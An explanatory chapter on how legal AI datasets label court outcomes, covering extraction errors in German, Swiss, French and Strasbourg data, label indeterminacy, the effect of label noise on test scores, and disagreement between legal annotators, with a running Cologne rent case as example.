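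Some databases already record the result of each case. France's Judilibre, for example, has a field for whether the Court of Cassation quashed the lower court's ruling or rejected the appeal. In *A Grammar of French Civil Cassation*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) checked this field in 200 randomly drawn decisions and found it right in 99.5%. But an appeal usually contains several complaints, and in 38.8% of the civil rulings that quashed at least part of a decision, the court accepted one complaint and rejected another. A single label for the whole ruling hides this, so Floro and colleagues split 86,464 rulings into 121,536 pairs of a complaint and the court's answer, and labelled each pair.

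A developer can also have people label some decisions by hand and train a classifier on them. *The Cambridge Law Corpus* (2023) did this to find the words that state the outcome in British judgments. A classifier can recognise phrases that nobody thought to put on a list, but it is hard to train because the words that state the outcome are a tiny part of a long judgment.

Finally, a developer can give the text to a language model with written instructions. *ChJGBench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, has the model choose "upheld", "partially upheld" or "rejected". If the reasons and the operative part differ, the model must follow the operative part. The Cologne mould judgment would be labelled "partially upheld".

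Newer methods aren't always more accurate. Floro and colleagues compared several on a harder task, naming the legal reason why a complaint succeeded. Their hand-written patterns matched the human labels in 91.4% of cases, compared with 87.3% for the language model Qwen3-32B. A stronger model would probably do better. The patterns also benefit from the Court of Cassation's fixed formulas, and German local courts may well write less uniformly.

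### Why German results are hard to label

A program might record a loss for the claimant whenever the Tenor contains a form of "dismiss", and a win otherwise. The table applies this rule to four possible results of the landlord's lawsuit against the tenant.

| Tenor | Label for the landlord | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant must pay €800; the court dismisses the rest of the claim | Loss | The landlord gets a third of the money |
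| The tenant must pay €2,400; the court dismisses the tenant's counterclaim | Loss | The landlord wins everything |
| The court dismisses the tenant's appeal | Loss | The landlord keeps what the local court awarded |
| The court sets the judgment aside and sends the case back | Win | Nobody has won yet |

All four labels are wrong or misleading. A longer list of patterns would fix some of them, but a developer would still have to decide what to do with partial success, which is common. For *Automated Tenor Analysis in German Legal Court Rulings*, an unfinished bachelor's thesis, Turic (2021) labelled 3,101 civil rulings by hand. The claim succeeded in 832, failed in 1,299 and partly succeeded in 893, and the other 77 contained no main decision. Claimants won 28% of the decided cases if partial successes count as losses, 57% if they count as wins, and 39% if they are removed. The choice of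 label can therefore change the result by 29 percentage points even when every ruling is read correctly. None of these figures is the win rate in German courts, because Turic collected many of the rulings by hand from several databases.

The cost order is an imperfect check on an outcome label, although the losing side normally pays. In the Cologne case, the landlord bears two thirds of the costs after losing two thirds of the claim. But the two sides split the costs or each bore their own in only 624 of Turic's rulings, so at least 269 of the 893 partial successes must have had a different cost order or none. A German court may order one side to pay all the costs if the other lost only a small part, and a judgment on part of a claim leaves the costs for later. A claimant can also win and still have to pay the costs if the defendant gave no cause for the lawsuit and accepted the claim at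 once.

In an appeal, the meaning of the outcome depends on who appealed. If the tenant lost in the local court and appeals, the landlord becomes the respondent, and "appeal dismissed" favours the landlord. If the landlord had appealed instead, the same words would favour the tenant. The program therefore needs each party's role and the lower court's result. Turic tried to infer the results of the two lower courts from the Tenor of the final ruling, using 300 disputes that had passed through three courts. This worked poorly, perhaps because only about 230 disputes were available for training. The lower courts' own rulings would be a better source, but few of them are public.

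Remittals and counterclaims need more than one label. An appellant whose case goes back to the lower court has won the appeal but may still lose the dispute, so a corpus should record the two results separately. Turic gave each Tenor exactly one main result and treated anything else as a rare exception. A single main result works for the Cologne judgment but can't represent a ruling in which the landlord wins the rent and the tenant wins back part of the deposit.

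### LawStats

In *LawStats*, Ruppert, Hartung and colleagues extracted outcomes from more than 50,000 decisions of the Federal Court of Justice. They asked only whether the appeal to that court had succeeded, so they didn't have to work out who had won the whole dispute.

Seven annotators with legal expertise marked up 1,850 randomly drawn decisions, including the phrases that state the result. The researchers then took 2,200 sentences from these decisions and trained a classifier to sort them into "successful", "not successful" and "irrelevant". The program classifies each of the first ten sentences of a new decision, and the sentence with the highest confidence score determines the label for the whole decision. Partial success counts as success.

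On 550 test sentences, the classifier reached an F-score of 0.91, compared with 0.46 for always choosing the most common class. Two experts then checked 100 whole decisions each. The program had labelled 173 of the 200 correctly (87%), reversed the outcome in 23, and relied on an irrelevant sentence in four. Some of these sentences were short lines with judges' names, which the classifier had learned to associate with an outcome. Given the sample size, the true accuracy is likely between about 81% and 91%, so several thousand of the 50,000 labels are probably wrong.

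The main cause of the wrong labels is that German judges announce success and failure in very similar long sentences. About a quarter of the wrong labels were partly right, such as when a partial success was labelled as a failure. The classifier is much simpler than today's language models, which would probably make fewer mistakes.

LawStats lets lawyers compare success rates by judge, panel or lower court. Twelve errors went in one direction and 11 in the other, so the overall success rate should be nearly right, but comparisons are less reliable. If every label had a 12% chance of being wrong, a court with a true success rate of 40% would appear to have a rate of 42%, and one with a true rate of 20% would appear to have a rate of 27%, shrinking a real difference of 20 points to 15.

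### How the Swiss benchmark reduced outcomes to two

Niklaus and colleagues started with six labels for appeals to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court: approval, partial approval, dismissal, partial dismissal, inadmissible and written off. An appeal often contains several requests, but the court has no standard way of listing its answers, so a program has difficulty separating them. The researchers therefore kept only the main request. They left out mixed results and appeals that were inadmissible or written off, then counted partial approvals as approvals and partial dismissals as dismissals.

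In the finished dataset, "approval" means that the court leaned towards granting the request. A label can be correct by this definition and still mislead a user. An appellant who received a tenth of what they had asked for may count as a winner, while a similar case may be missing from the dataset because the program also found the dismissal of the other nine tenths. A model trained on these labels can't estimate how likely the court is to grant a client's whole request.

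*Judgment outcome extraction for Swiss court rulings*, a bachelor's thesis (Buchholz, 2022), extended the method to courts across Switzerland. The program first finds the section with the ruling and then searches only there, to avoid matching phrases in the court's reasons. It skips sections longer than 3,000 characters, which probably contain other text by mistake. The thesis reports outcomes for 580,042 decisions, which is 94.53% of the ruling sections but 85% of all 681,360 documents. For one group of courts in the canton of Aargau, the program found an outcome in only 630 of 8,509 documents. Extraction can therefore also drop cases from a corpus, especially cases from courts with unusual formatting.

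Accuracy also varied between courts. In hand checks, all 100 labels from the Federal Supreme Court were right, but only 45 of 50 from Geneva were. Many Geneva rulings don't number the court's orders, so the program also has to search the introductory and closing text. If a tenth of all 47,876 Geneva labels are wrong, there are nearly 4,800 errors that nobody would find by checking only the Federal Supreme Court's labels.

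### Gaps in the Strasbourg database

Official data can be incomplete too. HUDOC, the public database of the European Court of Human Rights, lists the articles of the human rights convention that each applicant said the state had violated. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) gave this information for 50 cases to two legal experts, who noticed during a trial run that allegations were missing. The researchers then compared the database with the judgments and found inconsistencies in about 25% of the cases. According to the experts, HUDOC mainly records the principal allegation and leaves out subsidiary ones.

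The missing data concern what applicants alleged, so they don't show that a quarter of the court's recorded outcomes are wrong. But they affect the labels indirectly. Many researchers identify failed complaints by looking for articles that the applicant invoked and the court did not find violated. If HUDOC omits a subsidiary complaint that failed, the failure disappears from the data. Fifty cases are too few for a precise rate, and even with a random sample of that size, the true figure could be anywhere from about 14% to 40%. Xu and colleagues corrected their own cases from the judgments, but doing the same for the roughly 11,000 cases in a widely used benchmark would take far longer.

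### How wrong labels change a test score

Label noise in a test set can make a good model look bad. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, and the model is right in a share $a$ of cases. Suppose also that the label errors affect both outcomes equally and have nothing to do with the model's errors. The model's answer then matches the label in two situations. Both are right, which happens in a share $a(1-e)$ of cases, or both are wrong, which happens in a share $(1-a)e$. Adding these gives

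$$\text{measured accuracy} = e + a(1 - 2e).$$

If 10% of the test labels are wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time has a measured accuracy of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82. Even a perfect model would score 0.90. The label errors also shrink the gap between models, so a true difference of 5 points is measured as 4. A developer who knows the label error rate can recover the true accuracy by calculating (0.82 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.90.

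Extraction errors usually follow a pattern, however, and a model can learn it. Suppose a dataset defines any award to the claimant as a success, but the program that labels it records partial successes as losses. If partial successes make up 10% of the cases, 10% of the labels are wrong. A model that learns to reproduce every label, including the wrong ones, has a measured accuracy of 100% but is right in only 90% of cases. It would predict a loss for the Cologne landlord. Testing wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the same program labelled the test cases.

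Both examples follow from a more general formula. If $c$ is the share of cases in which the model and the label are both wrong, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a - e + 2c.$$

If the errors are independent, $c$ is 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.01, and the score is 0.82. If the model copies all the label errors, $c$ is 0.10 and the score is 1.00. For a model with a true accuracy of 90%, a 10% rate of wrong labels can therefore produce any score between 0.80 and 1.00, so the label error rate alone isn't enough to correct the score.

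In the French data, a model copied such mistakes. Floro and colleagues trained JuriBERT, a language model for French legal text, on labels produced by their text patterns, then compared the patterns' labels and the model's with human labels. JuriBERT was wrong in 1% to 4% of the cases the patterns had labelled correctly and in 82% of those they had labelled incorrectly. Qwen3-32B, which had not been trained on these labels, was wrong in 18% to 35% of the incorrectly labelled cases.

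### Cases that have no knowable label

Label indeterminacy occurs when the information needed for the right label doesn't exist, so a better reader couldn't correct it, unlike all the errors described so far. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) introduced the term in a study of patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. When doctors withdraw life support, the patient dies, and nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered. The outcome was unknowable for this reason for 1,650 of the 2,676 patients in the study.

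*Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) applies the idea to courts. If the Cologne landlord and tenant had settled for €1,000, no judge would have decided who was right. Leaving such cases out of a corpus causes selection bias, but to include them the developer must invent a court outcome. The same difficulty arises when the loser could have appealed and didn't, because the higher court might have reversed the ruling. Even if every hard case has one right answer, which legal philosophers have long debated, nobody can know whether a court would have reached it.

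Whether a label is indeterminate depends on what the developer wants to predict. The local court's award of €800 is a fact, and a tool that predicts local court judgments can use it as a label. The label becomes uncertain only if the tool is meant to predict what a higher court would decide. Lawyers could fairly object that an unappealed judgment is binding and that most clients need to know nothing more. This objection doesn't apply to settlements, because no court decided them.

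Steging and Zbiegień studied this problem using fair-trial complaints to the Strasbourg court. A Chamber of seven judges decides most cases, and a few go on to the Grand Chamber of 17 judges, whose decisions are final. The researchers tried to predict Grand Chamber decisions. They had 191 of these and 5,902 Chamber judgments for which they treated the Grand Chamber's answer as unknown. They compared nine ways of dealing with the Chamber judgments. The table shows how each would treat a case in which five judges voted for a violation and two against.

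| Method | Label for the 5–2 case | What the developer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the Chamber's result | Violation | The Grand Chamber would have agreed |
| Use only Grand Chamber cases | Left out | Cases reach the Grand Chamber at random |
| The same, with more weight on cases that resemble Chamber cases | Left out | Every case could have been referred, and the data include everything that affects referral |
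| Copy the most similar Grand Chamber case | Depends on that case | The program's measure of similarity makes legal sense |
| Use every judge's vote | Seven copies: five "violation", two "no violation" | All votes are equally valid |
| Average the votes | 0.71 | An average of legal opinions means something |
| One vote for a violation is enough | Violation | The judges who voted for a violation were right |
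| One vote against is enough | No violation | The judges who voted against were right |
| Keep only unanimous cases | Left out | Unanimous judges are right |

The models were trained on cases from before 2015 and tested on later ones. They were scored by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect predictions. On the 34 Grand Chamber test cases, models trained with the Chamber's own results scored −5, slightly worse than guessing. Models trained only on Grand Chamber cases scored 19, or 23 with the extra weighting. On the 871 Chamber test cases, models trained with the Chamber's own results scored 14, while those trained only on Grand Chamber cases scored about 0, or about 1 with the extra weighting.

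This is weak evidence that developers should train only on the highest court's decisions, because there were only 34 cases and the two better scores had standard deviations of 17 to 20 points across training sets. The result for individual predictions is stronger. For one Chamber case, the estimated chance of a violation was 93% if one vote for a violation was enough to label a case a violation, and 2% if the developer kept only unanimous cases. The gap was also 91 points for a second case. The researchers found nothing unusual about either case, but they chose both as illustrations, and most gaps are probably smaller.

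Nobody can check the assumptions, because that would require the Grand Chamber to decide thousands of cases that it never heard. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Testing the methods on cases with known outcomes can also fail to distinguish between them. In the medical study, Schoeffer and colleagues compared ten methods that performed similarly on patients whose outcome was known. For 19.6% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, however, at least one method predicted no chance of recovery and another predicted a chance above 10%. Two models could likewise both perform well on decided lawsuits but disagree completely about the disputes that settled.

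The choice also matters for bail, where a detained defendant cannot miss a court date. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) found that how such cases are treated could affect the results at least as much as the choice of model.

### Checking and repairing labels

The most useful but most laborious remedy for wrong labels is to have people read a random sample of the decisions and label them without seeing the program's answers. If they label the whole test set, a model that copies the program's mistakes gets a lower score. The training labels can still come from a program, as in the UK Employment Tribunal study by Watson and colleagues. Trained readers sometimes disagree, but their errors are unlikely to match those of a program that relies on text patterns.

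Even if every label in a sample is correct, some of the unchecked labels may be wrong. All 100 labels checked for the Federal Supreme Court were correct, from which Buchholz calculated with 95% confidence that the true accuracy was at least 96.4%. Up to 5,955 of the court's 164,402 labels could therefore still be wrong. By the same calculation, reducing the upper limit on the error rate to 1% would require about 370 checks without an error. It also helps to sample each court separately, along with difficult groups such as remittals and partial successes, because a random sample of all decisions may contain only a few of them.

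Noise-robust training is meant to help a model learn the right pattern despite wrong labels. One approach changes the loss function, the measure of error that a model minimises during training. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that, with unlimited data, a suitable loss function is guaranteed to lead to the same best classifier as clean labels would, provided the wrong labels are spread at random over all classes. Among 100 similar mould cases with 10 random errors, 90 labels are still correct. But if the labelling program mislabels every partial success, all the labels for those cases are wrong, and the model has no correct examples of them to learn from.

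Automatic cleaning has the same weakness. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) trains a model on one part of the data and uses it to select cases elsewhere whose labels look right. This can remove random errors, but if the model has learned the program's mistakes, it will also select cases with those mistakes.

A method that works on average can still fail particular people. In *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) study this problem in medical predictions and call it a "lottery of mistakes", because nobody knows which patients will receive the wrong answer. They suggest training many models on different plausible corrections of the same dataset and checking which predictions change. A developer of legal AI could use this to choose which rulings a person should read first, provided the corrections account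 for systematic errors.

Developers would avoid much of the trouble with German rulings if they stored more than "won" or "lost". For the Cologne case, a record could give the sum claimed (€2,400), the sum awarded (€800), who sued, who appealed and whether the case went back to a lower court. Developers could then define success to suit the task and change the definition without rereading the rulings.

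None of this helps with indeterminate labels, because someone who checks a settled case by hand will find only the settlement. Schoeffer and colleagues recommend predicting something else that is still useful and has a knowable answer. A tool for landlords could estimate how much local courts award in the mould cases they decide, with a warning that settled disputes may differ. If the developer needs to include settlements, it would be sensible to train models under several assumptions and show the user the range of answers.

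## Disagreement between legal annotators

The Cologne judgment states clearly that the tenant owes €800, so two careful readers should record the same sum. Many other labels depend on how a lawyer understands a passage. Suppose the judge had written that the tenant knew of the mould in January but waited until March to report it. German law requires tenants to report defects promptly, and those who don't may lose the right to a lower rent for that period. One lawyer may think the judge is applying this rule, and another that the judge is only recounting the facts.

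Annotation disagreement occurs when trained people give the same text different labels. This can happen because one of them has made a mistake or because both readings are defensible.

### Cohen's kappa

Two annotators will agree on some texts even if they both guess. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of texts on which the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

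In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro and colleagues had two legal experts answer a yes-or-no question about 1,015 pairs, each made up of a passage from a French ruling and an article of the Civil Code.

| | Second expert: yes | Second expert: no |
|---|---|---|
| First expert: yes | 425 | 83 |
| First expert: no | 256 | 251 |

The two experts agreed on 425 + 251 = 676 pairs, or 66.6%. The first expert answered yes to 50.0% of the pairs and the second to 67.1%. By chance, both would say yes to 0.500 × 0.671 = 33.6% of the pairs and no to 0.500 × 0.329 = 16.4%, so they would agree on 50.0%. Kappa is therefore (0.666 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500) = 0.33, which means their agreement was a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

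Kappa can be misleading when one answer is rare. The same two experts also judged a separate sample of 100 pairs. The first answered no to all of them, and the second answered no to 98. They agreed 98% of the time, but kappa is 0 because someone who always says no would agree with the second expert just as often. It is therefore best to publish the full table of answers along with kappa.

### Implicit citations in French rulings

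The experts had to decide whether a court had applied an article of law without naming it. Article 2274 of the Civil Code, for example, presumes that people act in good faith. One court applied it by writing that a growing rent debt was not enough to prove the debtor's bad faith, but a search for the article's number would miss that passage.

To find such passages, Floro and colleagues trained a model on passages that explicitly cite an article, with the citations masked. The model then matched passages without a citation to the closest articles, producing 40,566 candidate pairs. OpenAI's language model o3 checked these pairs under instructions to answer no if in doubt, and accepted 4,206. One of the researchers picked 1,015 of them, covering 418 articles.

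All three annotators had training in French civil law and co-wrote the paper. Two labelled everything, and the third settled the 339 pairs on which the first two disagreed.

| Third expert's ruling | Disputed pairs |
|---|---|
| No, the passage only gives facts or a party's claims | 147 |
| No, a special set of rules applies instead | 61 |
| No, for other reasons | 106 |
| Yes | 25 |

Some of these disputes are about real legal questions. In one passage, the court called the copy of a credit offer only "a beginning of proof in writing", a term from article 1361. The second expert answered yes. The first answered no because consumer credit has its own rules of proof, and the third agreed. Another dispute looks more like an oversight. The first expert answered yes even though the court was describing an argument, reporting that a party "denies" having given up a right.

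The third expert sided with the first in 73.5% of the disputes. This is weak evidence of whose judgment was better, because the first expert had answered no in 256 of the 339 disputes. Someone who always answered no would have sided with the first expert in 75.5% of them.

The final labels contain 450 yeses, or 44%, a lower share than either expert's. An estimate of how often courts had applied the suggested article would therefore be 44%, 50% or 67%, depending on which labels are used. The choice of labels can also reverse a ranking of models. The language model LLaMA-3.1-8B matched 65% of the final labels and Gemma-2-27B matched 49%, but LLaMA matched only 47% of the second expert's labels, while Gemma matched 69%. This happened because Gemma answered yes to 94% of the pairs and LLaMA to only 22%. Both models are old, but any two models that differ this much in how often they answer yes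 would have the same problem.

### Whether models fail where experts disagree

The best system in the study combined four language models and reached an F1 score of 0.70 and an accuracy of 77%. It wrongly answered yes for 66 pairs. Of these, 45 (68%) were disputed, although disputed pairs make up a third of the data.

This comparison exaggerates the effect. False positives can occur only in pairs with a final label of no, and 314 of those 565 pairs (56%) were disputed, so an even spread would have put 37 of the 66 false positives on disputed pairs. Error rates give a fairer comparison. The system wrongly classified as yes 14.3% of the disputed pairs labelled no and 8.4% of the undisputed ones. This difference is statistically significant, and so was the difference for seven of the nine simpler models the researchers tested. The difference hardly changed when they accounted for the length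 of the texts and the words they shared.

The paper's title claims more than this result supports. The system also made 172 false negatives, 161 of them on pairs where the experts had agreed. Overall, it was wrong on 27% of the agreed pairs but only 17% of the disputed ones. This doesn't show that the disputed pairs were easier, because their final label was nearly always no, and the system labelled about two thirds of all pairs no. Disagreement between experts therefore signals a higher risk of false positives, but not of errors in general.

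The system was also overconfident on disputed pairs. Among pairs it gave an 80% to 90% chance of a yes, the final label was yes for 98% of the agreed pairs but only 38% of the 24 disputed ones. Part of this gap arises because the third expert rarely said yes.

The filter limits how far the study's results apply to French rulings in general. o3 had accepted every pair in the dataset, so every pair labelled "no" is one that a fairly strong model had wrongly accepted. The experts hardly disagreed on the separate sample of 100 pairs that o3 had rejected. If both samples were typical, the two experts would agree on about 95% of all candidate pairs.

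The third expert confirmed that none of the 100 rejected pairs was an implicit citation. From this, Floro and colleagues calculated that fewer than about 3% of o3's rejections were wrong. Because o3 rejected 36,360 pairs, the dataset could still be missing up to about 1,100 implicit citations. These would be the ones that were hard for o3 to recognise, and models might do worse on them than on those in the dataset.

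### How other datasets treat disagreement

Most users of legal data could not make any of these comparisons, because they only get the final labels. In *I beg to differ*, Braun (2023) reviewed how the creators of legal datasets deal with disagreement and found that every dataset in the review had removed all traces of it. The publications often gave little information about how the creators turned the first annotations into the final label, known as the gold standard. A developer therefore can't tell a label that everyone agreed on from one that an expert chose after a long argument.

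*Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024) gives average agreement figures from the review, which covered 29 publications. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.76. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, similar measures that also work for more than two annotators, both averaged about 0.68. The French experts' 0.33 is far below these averages, partly because o3 had selected difficult pairs for them. The averages may also be too high, since researchers with poor agreement have a reason not to report it.

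### Two experts on the same human rights cases

Annotators can also disagree because they have too little information. For the RaVE dataset, Xu and colleagues had the two experts who noticed the gaps in the Strasbourg database read the facts of 40 judgments. Many applicants relied on several articles of the convention, so the 40 cases gave 76 case-article pairs. For each pair, the experts predicted whether the court had found a violation and highlighted the text that supported their prediction.

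The researchers compared the highlighting word by word, leaving out very common words. The mean kappa was 0.24, and it ranged from −0.03 to 0.56. This test is strict because kappa falls if one expert marks a whole sentence and the other only its key phrase, even though they have picked the same fact. On average, the facts of a case were 2,764 words long, of which the first expert highlighted 485 for each pair and the second 373.

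Xu and colleagues listed possible causes of disagreement, including ambiguous law, confusing accounts of the facts, missing information, carelessness and personal views, and looked for measurable signs of some of them. Agreement was lower when the facts had more paragraphs. It was also lower for complaints missing from the official database and for those under Article 6, the right to a fair trial, which has many separate parts. The mean kappa was 0.09 in one of these two groups and 0.15 in the other, compared with 0.28 and 0.26 for the remaining pairs. The experts said they had needed to know which part of Article 6 the applicant relied on and which complaint was the main one.

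The experts may have disagreed partly because they had to guess what the question was, which better instructions could fix. There was less evidence that ambiguous law caused the disagreement, and the experts even agreed more on cases where the judges had been divided. Xu and colleagues suggest this was because the law had settled by the time the experts read those cases, but they didn't test this explanation.

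The paper also reports that the experts' highlights overlapped more when they predicted different outcomes. This result is unreliable because the paper's description of how it coded the predictions implies the opposite. The other findings are also tentative, since they come from two experts and 76 pairs.

The researchers also measured which words had influenced the predictions of six older language models. The models predicted violations fairly well, with macro-F1 scores between 0.75 and 0.81, but the kappa between the words that influenced them and the words each expert selected was only 0.09 to 0.12. A model can therefore predict the outcome correctly while relying largely on words that neither expert considered important. But even a very good model couldn't match both experts closely, because the experts disagreed about which words were important.

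### Split votes among judges

Judges have read the case file and discussed it with colleagues, so carelessness is unlikely to explain their disagreements. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, collected judges' votes from about 11,000 Strasbourg cases. The judges were divided on about 7% of the 17,604 pairs of a case and an article. In most of the divided seven-judge Chambers, only one judge dissented.

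The researchers trained LegalBERT, an older language model, to predict violations from the facts. Its F1 score was 0.69 on 1,463 pairs with a unanimous vote, but 0.54 on 112 pairs with a split vote. Among the split votes, however, the researchers found no clear link between how closely the judges were divided and how difficult the case was for the model.

When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident, it is right 80% of the time. LegalBERT's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points on unanimous votes and 30 on split votes. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the model's raw scores by a constant, reduced these gaps to 3 and 8 points.

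A second test compared the model's probability of a violation with the share of judges who found one, to see whether the model was less confident when the judges were divided. If five of seven judges find a violation (71%) and the model gives a probability of 95%, the difference is 24 percentage points.

| Version of the model | Average distance, unanimous votes | Average distance, split votes |
|---|---|---|
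| Trained on the court's results | 25 | 41 |
| Trained on the judges' vote shares | 25 | 41 |
| Trained on results, with temperature scaling | 37 | 28 |

Training on vote shares made almost no difference. The F1 score on split votes fell to 0.46, so the predictions may have got worse, but 112 pairs are too few to be sure. Temperature scaling looks better on split votes only because it moves every prediction towards 50%, including predictions for cases on which all the judges had agreed.

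Developers in Germany can rarely use judges' votes to measure disagreement. A single judge decides in the local court, and most German courts with several judges keep the votes secret. Annotators are therefore usually the only source of information about disagreement over German rulings.

### Arguments of the German Constitutional Court

The largest of the German sets annotated for legal arguments shows how much agreement between annotators can improve with practice. In *Classifying proportionality*, Lüders and Stohlmann (2024) drew 300 decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court at random from the 3,371 in its official reports from 1951 to 2021. They wanted to find every sentence in which the court tests whether a state measure is proportionate. The standard test has four steps: the measure must have a legitimate aim, be suitable for achieving it, be necessary because no milder measure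 would do, and strike a fair balance between the interests involved.

In one of the decisions, a state had required people who submit building plans to hold certain qualifications. The court called this suitable and necessary in a single sentence, which is easy to label. Sentences about the purpose of a law are harder to label because they may belong to the test or only give background. The court also sometimes skips steps or doesn't name them.

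Thirteen people who had studied law for at least two years labelled the sentences. Each decision had three annotators in the first two rounds and two in the third. The researchers adjusted the guidelines slightly between rounds. The table gives Fleiss' kappa.

| Label | Round 1 (29 decisions) | Round 2 (56) | Round 3 (215) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any part of the test | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Legitimate aim | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
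| Suitability | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Necessity | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Balancing | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Part of the test, but no particular step | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

Agreement on the legitimate aim rose from almost none to a respectable level, so much of the early disagreement probably came from unclear instructions or lack of practice. But each round used different decisions, and some may have been easier than others. Agreement stayed low for sentences that belonged to the test but to no particular step. Lüders and Stohlmann expected this, because the law offers few criteria for recognising such sentences.

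Qualified lawyers who had done academic work on proportionality then decided the label for every sentence on which the annotators disagreed, and discussed the hardest ones as a group. The researchers published these final labels with the guidelines and each annotator's original labels. A developer can therefore train on the final labels and still look up which sentences the annotators disagreed on.

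Ringe's dataset on methods of interpretation has no record of disagreement between annotators, because one doctoral candidate in law labelled all 28 decisions. A single annotator can apply the criteria consistently, but nobody can tell from the dataset whether another lawyer would have chosen the same labels. This matters because, as Ringe acknowledges, lawyers have never agreed on exact definitions of the methods.

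It also makes the models' scores harder to interpret. Their mean F1 was 82.9 out of 100 for arguments from the wording of a statute but only 58.4 for arguments from its structure. The models may be bad at recognising structural arguments, or they may often have chosen a label another lawyer would have accepted. Ringe did write down reasons for borderline labels, so a reader who disagrees can at least see the reasoning. For example, one sentence sets out what a prisoner can do if the authorities seize a letter, "as here". Ringe labelled it a general statement about the law because the reference to the case is only incidental. Ringe plans to add more annotators.

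### Mistakes and defensible readings

Some researchers treat disagreement as a fault in the data and try to remove it with better guidelines, discussion or a third reader. Lüders and Stohlmann's experience supports this approach, as do the RaVE experts' complaints about missing information. If two annotators disagree because one overlooked a word, storing both answers keeps the mistake in the dataset.

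Others want to keep every annotator's reading, because they think disagreement provides information about the law. Braun criticises dataset creators for discarding what conflicting annotations might reveal. Floro and colleagues refer to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that legal terms have a core of settled meaning, but that it is uncertain whether they apply in cases outside that core. If annotators disagree mainly about the uncertain cases, a dataset with only one label for each makes the law look more certain than it is.

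The choice depends largely on how much disagreement remains after annotators have received clear instructions and reviewed their answers. The EU legislation study tested this on 200 legal provisions. Eight law students trained for more than ten rounds and then worked independently, with two or three of them labelling each provision. They then returned to the places where they had disagreed, without seeing the other students' answers. Seeing those answers might have tempted them to defer to whoever seemed most confident.

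After the students reviewed their annotations, Fleiss' kappa for the text of exceptions to a rule rose from 0.61 to 0.79, so the review evidently removed many slips. Kappa fell from 0.78 to 0.74 for rules of the form "if this, then that", and from 0.59 to 0.57 for the "then" part alone. The students had the same chance to correct themselves in all three tasks, so carelessness probably didn't cause the disagreement about "if–then" rules. They may have had different but defensible readings, or the guidelines may still have been unclear about where such a rule begins and ends. The study used legislation, so the figures could be different for court decisions.

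*Annotators-in-the-loop* (2023) proposes a procedure for Italian case law in which annotators record how certain they are and then negotiate. Negotiating may bring out reasons that a label alone can't show, but the more senior or stubborn annotator may also win.

A team can combine the two positions by correcting careless mistakes in a second review, then keeping the disagreement that remains and recording a short reason for each reading.

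### One sentence labelled in three ways

Suppose five lawyers read the sentence about the tenant who knew of the mould in January but waited until March to report it, and must decide whether the judge is applying the rule on reporting defects. Three say yes, because "waited" suggests that the tenant should have acted sooner. Two say no, because the sentence only describes what happened. A senior lawyer then reads the whole judgment, finds that the judge discusses the rule two paragraphs later, and decides that the earlier sentence is only part of the facts.

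| Method | Label | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Yes | Two of the five lawyers disagreed |
| Adjudication by the senior lawyer | No | Most of the first readers said yes |
| Distribution of labels | 60% yes, 40% no | The reasons, and whether anyone made a mistake |

The methods also teach a model different things. In training, a model is usually penalised according to the probability $p$ that it gives to yes. With the majority label the penalty is $-\ln p$, which gets smaller as $p$ approaches 1, so the model learns to be certain. With the distribution it is

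$$-0.6 \ln p - 0.4 \ln (1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p = 0.6$. The model then learns to be about as unsure as the lawyers were.

**Majority labels** are easy to produce and limit the influence of any one reader, but they can distort counts. If three of five lawyers said the rule was applied in each of 1,000 sentences, majority labels would give a count of 1,000, while adding up the share of lawyers who said yes for each sentence would give 600. Majority labels work best when most disagreements are random mistakes and there are at least three annotators. With yes-or-no labels, a third reader who only breaks ties gives the same result as a majority of three, so the final French labels are in effect majority labels.

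Adjudication suits questions that a closer reading can settle, such as how much the court awarded or whether a passage reports a party's argument. It is also useful for test sets, where developers need a clear standard. But the result depends heavily on one person, so the adjudicator should write down their reasons. Developers should also report scores separately for agreed and disputed texts, as Floro and colleagues did.

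**Label distributions** suit search tools and research on how lawyers read the law. A search tool could still show the mould sentence to someone looking for examples of the rule, but rank it below sentences that all five lawyers accepted. The drawback is the cost of hiring enough annotators. With two, the share can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Even with five, a 60% share is a rough estimate. If many more lawyers read the sentence, the share who said yes could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. It therefore makes sense to pay for extra readers only for texts on which the first two disagree.

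### Courts have to reach one answer

Courts must decide cases, and Floro and colleagues consider this a good reason to have a single final label. A judge can't order a tenant to pay 60% of a disputed debt just because three out of five lawyers think it is due. The argument is convincing for the outcome of a case. The Cologne court awarded €800, and a dataset of outcomes should record that sum whatever other lawyers think of the judgment.

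This argument is less convincing for labels that no court has assigned. The Cologne judge had to decide how much rent the tenant owed, but not whether a particular sentence states a fact or applies a rule. Two lawyers can agree on who won and why but still disagree about how to label that sentence.

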